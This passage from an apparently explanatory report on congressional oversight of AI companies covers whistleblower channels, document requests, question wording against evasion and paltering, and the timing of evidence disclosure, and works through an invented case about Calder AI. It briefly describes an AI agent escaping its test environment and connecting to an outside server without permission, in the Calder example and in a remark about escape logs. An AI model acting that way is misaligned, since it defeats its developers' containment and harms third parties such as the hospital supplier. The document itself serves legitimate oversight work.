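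SB 53 does give overseers useful records to request. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. At least every quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An attorney general who obtains these records can see which warnings reached the top of the company, and a chief executive who received the warnings will find it harder to claim not to have been told.

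Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

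Until such a law passes, people who help overseers could lose their jobs, as OpenAI's three safety researchers did, so overseers have to be careful with them. Money can also keep people quiet. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

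An overseer can reduce the danger by using a tip to decide which records to request. If a former engineer mentions an alert on 22 March, staff can request every security alert from February to April and then base their questions on those records. This protects the engineer and tests her account, since former employees can misremember or hold a grudge.

### Four chief executives in July 2020

The antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee spent more than a year preparing to question Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sundar Pichai of Google. The full committee announced the investigation on 3 June 2019, and document requests went to all four companies on 13 September, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Digital Markets Investigation*. By the time the chief executives testified on 29 July 2020, the subcommittee had held five other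 hearings. In his opening statement, its chairman, David Cicilline, also mentioned "hundreds of hours of interviews" (Rev, *Big Tech Antitrust Hearing Full Transcript July 29*). Over the whole investigation, the House antitrust subcommittee (2020) collected nearly 1.3 million documents from the companies and others.

Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the full committee, questioned Zuckerberg about Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram in 2012 and read him emails about it, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg pushes back on accusations that Instagram acquisition was illegal*. In one email, sent before the deal, Zuckerberg had told his chief financial officer that he wanted both to "neutralize a potential competitor" and to improve Facebook's service by integrating Instagram's products. Zuckerberg denied that Facebook had bought Instagram to stamp out competition, International Business Times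 reports. But when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a similar app that Facebook was developing in early 2012, he answered "that's correct" and agreed that the two companies had competed in mobile cameras, according to Digital Trends.

The emails showed that Zuckerberg had seen Instagram as a possible competitor before he bought it, but not that the purchase was illegal, and he could point to the second motive in his message. The Technology Policy Institute's *Is There Evidence of Antitrust Harm* examined the documents the committee released that day and found mostly rapid growth and innovation rather than obvious anticompetitive conduct.

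According to EPIC's *House Judiciary Committee Reports on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), the subcommittee's majority went further in its report that October, concluding that the four companies' dominance had reduced consumer choice and weakened innovation, and that the FTC had neglected its antitrust powers. The FTC sued Facebook two months later. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not proved that the company, now called Meta, held a monopoly. A leader's old emails are strong evidence of what he thought at the time, but the legal case depended largely on the state of the market years later.

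### The Hayne Royal Commission

Australia's government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to investigate misconduct by banks, pension funds and other financial companies. His royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, began by asking the companies to describe their own misconduct over the previous decade. Its lawyers then worked through case studies in 2018, most about one failing at one company. Before a hearing, the company supplied documents, and the executive due to testify usually gave a written statement. The lawyers could compare the two, then question the executive for hours.

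The encyclopedia article *Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry* describes a case study of National Australia Bank (NAB), which paid outsiders called introducers to refer borrowers to it. Counsel assisting the commission reminded the bank's witness that NAB bankers and introducers had engaged in fraud, then turned to the bank's own description of events. "We see no reference here to any fraudulent conduct," counsel said, and called the language "very qualified". The bank's wording could have been accurate, but counsel could see what it left out because they already knew about the fraud.

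Counsel used the same approach on AMP, a wealth manager that had charged customers for financial advice they never received. They went through the company's statements to ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, with a senior executive, Jack Regan, who accepted that AMP had misled the regulator roughly 20 times. AMP's chief executive resigned within days. ASIC already had those statements, but the commission could compare them with the company's internal records.

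The commission heard more than 250 witnesses over 69 days and made 76 recommendations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It had so many exhibits that it published a separate list of them. Gilbert + Tobin counts 19 referrals of companies to regulators for further action, while Hall & Wilcox, another law firm, counts 24 for potential criminal prosecution in *The Financial Services Royal Commission*.

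### What preparation costs

Ten and a half months passed between the House subcommittee's document requests and its hearing with the chief executives. An AI company may replace its leading model more than once in that time. Reading is also slow. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 11 years to read 1.3 million documents at one minute each. Search software shortens this a great deal, but people still have to read what it finds.

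A company can comply with a broad request by sending so many irrelevant files that the important ones are hard to find. Staff can instead ask for named people's messages about named events, and for the most important records first. But a narrow request may miss a revealing document that the company holds.

Companies also withhold documents by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice. A company that expects trouble may have its lawyers commission the incident report so that it can claim privilege over the entire report. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. Congress does not consider itself bound by this privilege, but committees often negotiate over it. Privilege doesn't cover the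 underlying facts, so an engineer can describe what she saw on 22 March even if she later told a lawyer about it.

Leaks are a particular danger with AI records. A log that shows how an agent escaped from a test may also show an attacker how to break in, and a document about a model's design would be valuable to competitors. In 2019, about 7,000 pages of documents from Ted Kramer's lawsuit against Facebook leaked. The overseer's staff can lower the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises, but they then depend on the company for access whenever they want to check something.

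A small overseer can do a useful part of this work quickly. Two staff members could probably collect a company's public claims, sort them by date and interview one or two former employees within a couple of weeks. They would miss most of the contents of the internal records, but they would know which claims conflict and which documents to demand first.

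## Wording questions so that they are hard to evade

Once an overseer knows which of a company's claims conflict, the next step is to write questions about those conflicts. Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people admit a problem. In one experiment, 8% of people selling a faulty music player admitted the fault when the buyer asked what they could say about the player, and 89% did when the buyer asked what problems it had.

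### From an open account to a closed question

The best-known form of information-gathering interview is the PEACE model, named for its five stages: planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. Police in England and Wales adopted it in the early 1990s, after wrongful convictions based on false confessions. Australia, New Zealand and Norway also use it, according to *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024).

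In the planning stage, the interviewer decides which facts the interview has to establish and reads the record. In the engage and explain stage, she builds rapport and sets out the ground rules. She might tell an engineer at an AI company that she wants as much detail as possible, and that "I don't know" is a good answer if it is true. This makes the engineer less likely to guess.

The engineer's account takes up most of the interview. The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "Tell me everything that happened from the first alert until you shut the agent down." The engineer decides what to include, so she may mention something the interviewer didn't know to ask about. The interviewer then asks probing questions to get more detail on one part of the account, such as "You said you told your manager. What exactly did you tell him?" Last come closed questions, which allow only a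 yes, a no or a single fact, such as "Was that before or after noon on 23 March?" These get specific details that staff can check against a log or an email.

If the interviewer starts with closed questions, the engineer learns what interests the interviewer and can limit her answers to that. She may also pick up details from the questions and repeat them as her own memories.

At closure, the interviewer summarises the engineer's account and asks her to correct it or add to it, which makes it harder for her to say later that she was misunderstood. During evaluation, the interviewer checks the account against the record, lists what is still missing and assesses her own questioning.

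POGO's guide for congressional staff gives nearly the opposite advice about hearings. It warns against open-ended questions, because they let a witness waste time, and recommends switching to yes-or-no questions when a witness rambles. Both pieces of advice make sense in their own setting, since an open question can easily use up a senator's five minutes, while staff counsel with a whole day has time for a twenty-minute answer. A committee can therefore ask its open questions in a private interview and save its closed questions for the hearing.

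### Asking directly

Sometimes an overseer fails to learn something only because nobody asked. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) examined negotiators with something to hide, in one study of 80 participants and another of 74 pairs. Rogers and colleagues recount that in a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. Direct questions were particularly effective against omissions, but they may have increased outright lies.

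For an overseer, this is usually a good trade. A lie is a specific claim that a log can disprove, and telling it to a committee may be a crime. Leaving out something that nobody asked about rarely has consequences. But Schweitzer and Croson compared asking a direct question with asking nothing, so their results give little guidance on wording.

*Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of wording a question. The first is general and mentions no problem. The second mentions a problem but presumes that it doesn't exist ("The neighbors are quiet, right?"), and the third presumes that it does ("How noisy are the neighbors?"). The table gives the share of people who admitted the problem for each wording.

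| Setting | General question | Presumes no problem | Presumes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined job interview about minor misconduct at work (900 people, online) | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Recruitment meeting about staff complaints (101 people, face to face) | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Sale of a faulty iPod (219 people, online chat) | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

In the recruitment meeting, participants played a hiring manager at a consulting firm whose junior staff had sued over abusive treatment and were still complaining. They would earn an extra dollar if the candidate, who secretly worked for the researchers, took the job. Every candidate mentioned that the firm had had "some trouble in the past". Some then asked about its current culture, others asked the manager to confirm that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, and the rest asked how many there had been. Managers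 asked about the culture mentioned an average of 1.94 perks, such as free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays", while those asked for a number mentioned 0.66.

The managers who concealed the complaints didn't seem to feel they had been dishonest, since they rated their own honesty about the same whichever question they heard. A chief executive who answers "How is your safety culture?" by describing his training budget may likewise believe he has answered the question.

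The iPod experiment suggests why wording matters. The player had twice frozen and lost all its music. Sellers rated how much the buyer seemed to know on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.30 after the general question and 3.72 after "What problems does it have?" They also thought the buyer who asked about problems was more willing to ask tough questions. Minson and colleagues conclude that people use a question to judge how likely the asker is to catch them out.

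In the iPod sale and the imagined job interview, about two thirds of the gain over the general question came from mentioning the problem at all, even in a way that presumed there was none. Minson and colleagues did not test a neutral question such as "Does it have any problems?", which overseers would often want to ask. In the recruitment meeting, the question that presumed a problem also asked for a number, which may partly explain the 100%.

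Questioning a chief executive is unlikely to yield anything like 100%, because an executive can reject the premise of a question, which hardly anyone does to win a dollar. Minson and colleagues also tested only people of roughly equal status.

### Dodges and misleading truths

Direct questions don't prevent paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play the seller of a piece of land that was worth far more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The students asked the buyer, who was working for the researchers, whether he planned to. He did, but depending on the condition, he admitted it, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

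| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth deceived the sellers about as well as the lie did. Before the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, the sellers trusted him about equally in all three conditions. Those told the misleading truth had asked a yes-or-no question and received neither a yes nor a no, but few of them seem to have drawn the right conclusion.

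People can learn to recognise paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 online participants short definitions of lying, omission and paltering, then asked them to classify nine examples. On average, participants correctly identified 2.58 of the three palters. Committee staff could give members a similar exercise before a hearing, although palters are probably harder to spot in a live answer than on a page.

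Listeners catch more dodges when the answer strays further from the question. Rogers and Norton repeated their mock debate with 243 people and added a question about the War on Terror, which the speaker again answered by talking about health care. Of those who heard this question, 70% remembered it, compared with 54% of those who heard the one about illegal drugs. The War on Terror group also rated the speaker as less likeable and trustworthy, while the dodge about drugs did not measurably lower his ratings. In another of their experiments, viewers preferred a smooth answer to the wrong question over a halting answer to the right one. An executive who hesitates because he is trying to be accurate may therefore make a worse impression than one who smoothly evades the question.

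Rogers and Norton also tested a simple remedy on 288 people. When the text of the question was on the screen while the speaker answered, 88% of those who saw the dodge remembered what he had been asked, compared with 39% when the text wasn't shown. Rogers and Norton suspect that a vague caption such as "the economy" could help a dodger, because an answer on a related subject would seem to fit. A committee could easily display each question in full. It could also give one staff member the written questions and have her tell the chair whenever an answer doesn't match. The viewers in these experiments were watching a debate, so the results don't show how often questioners miss a dodge. But a member who is looking down at her next question may well miss one.

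### Five rules for wording

Each question should cover one point. POGO also recommends this, and advises keeping questions short and free of jargon. A witness who hears three questions at once can answer the easiest and appear to have answered them all. The House Democrats' August letter to OpenAI opened with a question in eight parts. Numbering each part as a separate question would have made any gaps in the reply easier to see.

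The question should also name the system and the period. "Your models" could mean only the models customers use, which would leave out the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. "Recently" could mean last week. If the definitions make a question too long, the questioner can state them first: "For the next few questions, 'model' means any model your company has trained, released or not."

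Before asking a question, the questioner should work out the most misleading true answer and reword the question to rule it out. Rogers and colleagues give the example of the journalist Jim Lehrer's January 1998 interview with President Clinton about Monica Lewinsky. Lehrer asked, "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" and Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so his present-tense answer was true. Lehrer's wording made evasion easier because it presumed that there had been no relationship. "Was there ever a sexual relationship?" would have been harder to evade in this way, especially if Lehrer had asked it again after Clinton answered in the present tense. Sam Altman's 2023 statement to senators that he had no equity in OpenAI raises a similar problem, because he had an indirect interest through an investment fund.

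Words other than verbs can also leave gaps. "Were you aware?" covers only what the chief executive knew, while "Did anyone at the company know?" covers everyone there. The company may also use "breach" in a technical sense that excludes the event in question.

When a witness gives a list, the questioner should ask "What else?" until the witness says there is nothing else, then ask him to confirm that the list is complete. If he has left something out, he now has to add it or make a false statement.

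The last rule is to repeat the question when the witness dodges it, preferably in the same words, because a new wording gives him something new to answer. If he dodges again, the questioner can ask whether his answer is yes, no or "I don't know". This takes time, so the most important question should come early. The blogger thezvi points out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Representative Jill Tokuda, at a House hearing on AI in June 2025, asked two other questions before the one about superintelligence and left too little time for an answer.

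Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a typical partial answer at the same hearing. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi put it to him that Anthropic's model Claude, given someone's diary for a year, could accurately guess what the writer had left out. "Sometimes that's accurate," Clark said, and added that American intelligence services should use such systems. "Sometimes" could mean one time in twenty or nineteen times in twenty. A good follow-up would have been "How often, in your own tests?"

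### Rewriting "Are your models safe?"

Suppose a senator wants to question the chief executive of Calder AI, the invented company in the claims table, about the March break-in at a hospital supplier and the possible earlier incident in January.

| Version | Question | Likely evasion | Gap in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Are your models safe?" | "Safety comes first in everything we build." | "Safe" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can check the answer. |
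| Step 1: name the danger | "Do your models break out of their test environments?" | "That has never harmed a single customer of ours." | The hospital supplier was not a customer. |
| Step 2: name the system and the period | "Between 1 January and 30 June, did any Calder model, released or unreleased, break out of a test environment?" | "There was one confirmed case, in March, and we announced it." | If Calder never investigated the January event, it isn't a "confirmed case". |
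| Step 3: close off the narrow truth | "In that period, did any of those models connect to an outside computer without permission, whether or not Calder investigated?" | "I'm not aware of anything beyond what we've announced." | The answer covers only what he knows himself. |
| Step 4: ask for a number from a record | "According to Calder's network logs, how many times did that happen?" | "I don't have that number with me." | The number exists, and someone at Calder can look it up. |

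After step 4, an auditor can compare any number Calder gives with the logs. If he says "I don't have that number", the senator should ask who has it and when the committee will get it. Staff can check even that answer, since Calder's emails may show that someone sent him the number the week before.

The senator doesn't have to ask all five versions. Her staff can go through them in advance, with one person playing the chief executive and trying to evade each one, so that she can start with the last. She would have to read out the definitions from steps 2 and 3 before asking it, because it depends on them.

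### Unfair presumptions and narrow questions

"How many times did that happen?" presumes that it happened at least once. This is fair to Calder, which has already announced the March incident, but it would be unfair to a company with no known incident, and it might not work there either. Minson and colleagues asked 500 people online to imagine a job interview about how they used their time at work. When the interviewer asked about personal email or social media, which many people use at work, 29.7% admitted using them if he presumed they did, compared with 6.8% if he presumed they didn't. When he asked about online gaming, which is much rarer, the figures were 1.9% and 1.0%, which is not a significant difference. He also received the lowest ratings for warmth and competence when he presumed that they gamed at work.

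A false presumption can also distort an honest witness's memory. Minson and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car on a country road. She asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn. The film showed no barn, but a week later these people were more likely than the others to remember one. An engineer who hears "When did your manager tell you to ignore the alert?" might come to remember an instruction that nobody gave. This is another reason to get the open account first.

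The best safeguard is to presume only what the overseer already has good evidence for. At a public hearing, a wrong presumption lets the witness give an easy and truthful denial, which may get more attention than the rest of his testimony. Without good evidence, the overseer can ask a neutral question about a specific problem, such as "Did any model connect to an outside computer without permission?" If the answer is yes, she can then ask how many times without presuming anything. Adding "if any" to a question about numbers is a reasonable compromise. It may weaken the pressure to disclose, but it still shows the witness that she knows what to ask about.

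Precise questions have the opposite weakness, because a witness can answer one truthfully without disclosing what falls just outside it. If Calder had another breakout on 3 July, the question about January to June would miss it. The reference to network logs in step 4 also leaves a gap. If Calder had deleted the January logs, the chief executive could truthfully say that the logs show one event. The senator should ask whether the logs cover every test environment and every day of the period.

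She can also finish each topic with a broad question, such as "Is there anything you haven't told us that would change how we understand your answers?" Broad questions did badly on their own in the experiments, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do better after precise ones. They probably do, because by then the witness has a better idea of how much the questioner knows. If the July breakout later comes to light, the chief executive also can't say that the committee asked him only about the first half of the year.

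## Using evidence: when to show what you know

An overseer who holds a revealing document has to decide when to show it. If a senator begins by reading out an email, the chief executive can fit his account to it. If she first asks him what happened, he has to answer without knowing whether she has the email.

In the early 2000s, psychologists in Sweden and Britain turned this idea into a technique, the strategic use of evidence. According to Hartwig's *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), some police manuals of the time recommended opening with the evidence, and others hardly discussed when to reveal it.

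The interviewer first asks for a free account and then asks specific questions around the evidence, without revealing it at either stage. In Hartwig's example, the police know that someone saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime. They ask whether he has a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove. A liar may well contradict the evidence here. The questions also deal with innocent explanations. If the suspect's sister borrowed the car, he will probably say so now, and if he says that nobody else drove it, he can't easily blame her later. The interviewer reveals the sighting only after these questions, and then asks him to explain any conflict with his answers.

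The technique works because people with something to hide tend to leave it out of a free account. When they are then asked about something related to it, they can either admit something that may incriminate them or deny something the interviewer may be able to prove. Hartwig found that guilty mock suspects tended to choose denial. Innocent ones mostly said they had just told the truth as it happened, and many believed their innocence would show. They were therefore more willing to mention awkward facts, such as having touched a briefcase from which someone had stolen money.

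Early disclosure removes this difference. Once the interviewer has mentioned fingerprints on the briefcase, both guilty and innocent suspects will say they touched it, and she can judge them by little except their manner.

### From vague to precise

The interviewer can also reveal a single piece of evidence in stages. Psychologists plan the stages with the evidence framing matrix, which sorts descriptions of the evidence by how strong the source is and how precise the description is. The table adapts an example from Vrij and colleagues, in which a camera filmed a suspect collecting a package at a railway station.

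| | Low precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We've heard that you were at the station recently." | "We've heard that you took a package from a locker there on the evening of 24 August." |
| Strong source | "A security camera filmed you at the station recently." | "A security camera filmed you taking a package from a locker there at 7.30 pm on 24 August." |

The interviewer starts at the top left and ends at the bottom right, and asks for an explanation after each statement. A liar who has denied being at the station may then say he changed trains there, and later that he picked something up for a friend. Each new version conflicts with the one before, so the interviewer can compare the liar's answers with each other as well as with the evidence. Everything the interviewer says has to be true. She can say less than she knows, but she can't claim to have a film that doesn't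 exist.

In a mock-theft experiment with 195 participants, researchers compared this gradual method with revealing all the evidence early or all of it late. Vrij and colleagues report that moving from vague to precise produced the clearest differences between liars and truth-tellers.

### How much the technique helps

Hartwig's main experiment involved 82 Swedish police trainees. Half had about three hours of training in the technique, including watching videotaped examples and practising on each other. The rest had no training and could question the suspect however they liked. Each trainee read a short case file, interviewed one mock suspect who either had or had not committed a mock crime, and then judged whether the suspect was lying.

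In an earlier experiment, Hartwig had 116 students watch recorded interviews in which the interviewer revealed the evidence either at the start or at the end. American researchers later ran a training trial with 59 law enforcement officers. Each officer interviewed a mock suspect who had either committed a simulated security breach or done something harmless.

| Who judged the suspects | Correct with the technique | Correct without it |
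|---|---|---|
| 116 students watching recordings (late or early disclosure only) | 61.7% | 42.9% |
| 82 Swedish police trainees | 85.4% | 56.1% |
| 59 American officers | 65% | 43% |

Training also helped the innocent. Trained Swedish interviewers believed 85% of the truth-tellers, while untrained ones believed 57.1%. The students who watched late disclosure were much worse at recognising the truth. Hartwig suspects that they noticed when a statement conflicted with the evidence but gave no credit when it matched. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with a chief executive she already distrusts.

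The American result is much weaker than the Swedish one. The untrained officers did worse than chance, which makes the technique look better by comparison. With roughly 30 officers in each group, the trained officers' 65% accuracy is not clearly better than chance. Training probably helps, but an overseer should not expect to be right 85% of the time.

Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight experiments in which liars' statements were much less consistent with the evidence than truth-tellers' statements. The difference was a little over one standard deviation (d = 1.06). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would be less consistent with the evidence than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 77% of the time.

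*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) updated that work and added studies of gradual disclosure. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually rather than early. But the review found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of the effects, as can happen when journals mostly publish striking results. Vrij and colleagues add that most of the research comes from a few laboratories, so independent tests might find smaller effects.

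It isn't clear whether disclosing evidence late or gradually works better. *Strategic disclosure of evidence* (Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson, 2016) describes experiments in which people played terrorists or builders in a video game and then answered questions about it. Interviewers in those experiments caught more liars when they disclosed evidence gradually. In another experiment, which used mock terrorist acts such as moving bomb materials, late disclosure brought out more signs of lying.

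### Getting new facts

Overseers often want new facts more than they want to catch a liar. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* (May, Granhag and Tekin, 2017) tested whether the technique can help interviewers get them. In the study, 88 people carried out a mock crime in three parts. The interviewer had evidence about the first two parts but not the third.

Some suspects heard all the evidence at the start. With the others, the interviewer asked about each part before revealing the evidence on it, and she used one of two styles. In the confrontational style, she told suspects whose answers conflicted with the evidence that they were obviously withholding information, and moved on without letting them reply. In the non-judgmental style, she described the evidence, let them comment and responded calmly.

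Both styles produced more contradictions than early disclosure. The non-judgmental style also drew out more new information about the third part of the crime than early disclosure did. May and colleagues think this happened because suspects overestimated how much the interviewer knew about that part, and because she had kept the atmosphere good enough for them to keep talking.

All of these suspects were guilty, and the interviews lasted only about seven minutes. Earlier experiments also suggest the opposite about style. In one described by May and colleagues, confronting suspects drew out more new information than disclosing the evidence early, but asking them to explain their inconsistencies did not. Some of the suspects had apparently given up on explaining. The case for a calm manner is therefore fairly tentative. But staff lawyers who have a whole day with a witness lose little by hearing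 his explanation, and it may contain something they can check.

### A message on 24 March

Calder AI, the invented company in the claims table, said publicly that it learned of the March break-in on 9 April. Suppose committee staff have now obtained the log of Calder's alert system. According to the log, the system alerted the chief executive by message at 4.10 pm on 24 March that an agent had left its test environment and reached an outside server. Someone opened the message from his account at 4.32 pm.

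Staff first list the innocent explanations. An assistant may read his alerts for him. He may have taken the message for a drill, or opened it without reading it. The log's clock may be wrong, which staff can check with an engineer beforehand. Or he may have meant that Calder finished its formal report on 9 April. The questions have to cover these possibilities without pointing to 24 March, so staff ask about his general habits and about the whole period before 9 April.

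| Step | Question | Answers that fit the log | Answers that conflict with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free account | "Take us through how you found out about the break-in, from the first thing you heard to the announcement." | "I got an alert in late March. I rang our head of security, who said it was under control. The full report came on 9 April." | "Our head of security came to my office on 9 April and told me." |
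| 2. Access | "How do security alerts reach you, and who else can open them?" | "On my phone. My assistant can open them too, but she leaves them to me." | "On my phone. Nobody else can open them." |
| 3. Habits | "What do you do when one arrives, and how do you know whether it's a drill?" | "I read it and ring someone if it looks serious. Drills have a label." | "I read every one. Drills have a label." |
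| 4. Last chance | "Before 9 April, did any person or system tell you that a Calder model had reached an outside computer?" | "Yes, the alert I mentioned." | "No." |
| 5. Weak source, vague | "We've heard that you may have known before 9 April. Can you help us with that?" | (Staff can skip this step.) | "There may have been some talk among the engineers." |
| 6. Strong source, vague | "Calder's own records suggest that you heard in March." | (Staff can skip this step.) | "I may have seen something in passing." |
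| 7. Strong source, precise | "The alert log has a message to you at 4.10 pm on 24 March. Someone opened it from your account at 4.32. What happened?" | "That's the one. I rang him straight afterwards." | "I must have opened it without reading it." |

The answers in the last column conflict with the log and with each other. The chief executive said he reads every alert, so he can't easily say now that he left this one unread. He has also ruled out the assistant and the drill as explanations. He may still have forgotten a message from months ago, and staff can't tell from the log whether he did. They can look for other evidence, such as a record of a call from his phone to the head of security that afternoon.

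The chief executive whose answers fit the log still has to explain why he told the public that Calder learned of the break-in on 9 April. But he has given the committee a true answer and a new fact, the phone call, which staff can check with the head of security. Staff also still have the minutes about the head of safety's request for a pause and can follow the same steps with them.

If he says at step 2 that his assistant handles his alerts, staff should probably stop there and interview her before they reveal the log. Otherwise he could tell her about the log before she gives her own account.

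### When the evidence is wrong

In most of these experiments the evidence was correct, because the researchers had arranged it. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* (van Beek, Bull and Chen, 2021) looked at what happens when the evidence is wrong. Fifty police interviewers, with an average of 15 years' experience, each questioned a student about a teacher's missing phone. Some of the students had taken it, and others had only picked it up and dropped it. The interviewers' file included a schoolmate's statement that the suspect had asked him about selling a similar phone. The interviewers didn't know that the schoolmate had made this up.

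When the interviewers brought up the statement, all the suspects denied that the conversation had taken place. They said they had once quarrelled with the schoolmate and didn't trust him, and they offered an alibi the police could check.

| Interviewer's response | Number of interviewers |
|---|---|
| Took up the correction, for example by promising to check the alibi | 11 |
| Stayed neutral, or moved on to the next topic | 35 |
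| Dismissed the correction | 4 |

More experienced interviewers were less likely to take up the correction. Van Beek and colleagues suggest that many of them may have trained years earlier, when courses put less emphasis on alternative explanations. The interviewers were also following a written plan, which may have discouraged them from pursuing something new. Eleven of the neutral interviewers showed a more open mind in their comments afterwards. Eight thought the suspect might be innocent, and three wanted someone to look into the schoolmate's statement. But the suspects could not have known this from the interview.

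Overseers who rely on leaks face the same danger. A leaked log may be an early draft or an extract without the entries that explain it, and the person who leaked it may have misunderstood it. Overseers can misread even a genuine log if it records times in a different time zone. A message sent from London at 1 am on 24 March arrives in California on 23 March. If a senator uses the wrong date to accuse a chief executive, the executive can truthfully correct her and cast doubt on the rest of her evidence. Van Beek and colleagues point out that guilty suspects who hear false evidence may conclude that the police "have nothing".

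As with a tip, the overseer should use a leak to request the original record and wait for it before making an accusation. If she can't get the original, she can use the interview to test the leaked copy. She might ask whether Calder keeps a log of alerts to senior staff, who can edit it and which time zone it uses. If the witness says an entry is wrong, the overseer should ask what would prove it and have someone check before she repeats the claim. Madfors and Oleszkiewicz argue for training interviewers to reveal evidence in a way that establishes whether it is reliable. They say this can make interviewers more willing to seek clarification.

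### Executives who have seen the documents

Unlike a mock suspect, a chief executive often knows what evidence the interviewer has. The House subcommittee that questioned Mark Zuckerberg about his emails in 2020 had collected many of its documents from the companies it was investigating. A company's lawyers keep copies of whatever they hand over and can usually guess which pages will cause trouble.

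Showing evidence before asking about it makes it harder to catch a lie, but it may produce more truth. May and colleagues explain that guilty suspects tend to be open about anything they think the interviewer already knows, because hiding it seems pointless. If Calder's chief executive knows that the committee has the alert log, he will probably admit that he received the message, which gives the committee the date it wanted. But the committee learns less about whether he would have volunteered the date, and it still has to worry about events it has no documents for.

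Lawyers also help executives rehearse their answers. The suspects in May and colleagues' experiment had 10 to 15 minutes to prepare, while a chief executive may have several weeks to go through each document with lawyers and find an explanation that fits it. Legal preparation also tends to encourage short answers and claims not to remember, which leave little for the evidence to contradict.

Lawyers also object on principle. Sukumar and colleagues set out the case that withholding evidence from a criminal suspect is unfair, because his lawyer can't give useful advice without knowing what the police have. Some legal scholars call it passive deception. Surprise can also distress an honest person enough that he gives inconsistent answers. Someone in custody is much more vulnerable to this than a chief executive with a legal team beside him. But even an executive can't be expected to remember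 one message out of thousands, and the committee learns very little from a contradiction caused by poor memory.

Withholding evidence until the interview can also discourage cooperation. In a study that Sukumar and colleagues describe, criminal defence lawyers read about a burglary suspect. Lawyers who saw the police's evidence before the interview tended to give advice about the case itself. Those who learned of it only during the interview often advised silence or demanded to see the evidence. A committee that surprises a chief executive with documents in a voluntary interview may get one good contradiction and no further cooperation.

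Sukumar and colleagues suggest that, as a compromise, the police describe the type and quality of their evidence beforehand but hold back some critical details. A committee could tell Calder that it has the system's logs and will ask about alerts to senior managers in March and April, without identifying the message of 24 March. The chief executive then has a fair chance to refresh his memory. If he still gives 9 April as the date, forgetfulness becomes a less convincing excuse.

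### What works without surprise

An overseer can follow the same order even when the company holds all the records. She first tells the company to preserve them, then asks for a written account of the key dates, and demands the records only after the account arrives. The company knows what its files contain, so it may well answer correctly, but its lawyers have to commit to an account before they know which records she will examine. If she asks for the account and the logs in the same letter, as the House Democrats did in August 2026, the company can write the account to fit the logs it plans to release. Waiting for the account delays the records, which could matter if a dangerous model is still running.

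An overseer keeps some element of surprise when she uses records from outside the company, because the company's lawyers may not know what they contain. In the Calder example, the hospital supplier has its own server logs, and a cloud provider or a former contractor may have other records. The overseer can compare these with Calder's account before she shows them to anyone.

The questions that rule out innocent explanations are also useful when the witness knows what to expect. A chief executive who has seen the log will have an explanation ready, but the committee can still ask who had access to his account, what he did after the message arrived and whom he told. If his explanation is false, other people and records may contradict his answers. Showing him the log at the start of this topic saves time and does little harm if he already has a copy.

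An overseer with no documents can ask the witness for details that someone else can check, such as the names of people in a meeting or the time of a phone call. Liars want to sound detailed, but they tend to avoid details that could expose them. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers did. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations overall, and 0.80 when interviewers explicitly asked for such details. The request doesn't depend on surprise, so a committee can put it in the invitation, which makes it hard to call unfair. A chief executive may give few details only because of legal advice, but staff can check any he does give.

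Vrij and colleagues also recommend mixing expected questions with unexpected ones, such as questions about planning, because liars prepare answers only to the questions they foresee. Calder's chief executive has surely rehearsed an answer about when he learned of the break-in, but he may not have prepared one about how the company chose 14 April for the announcement, who wrote the first draft or what the lawyers took out of it. If an early draft gives a date in March, the committee has its evidence without having to surprise him with the log.

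## Asking for promises and checking whether they were kept

A chief executive who has just explained an incident will often promise that it won't happen again. An overseer may want a more specific commitment, such as a date by which the company will give its logs to an auditor.

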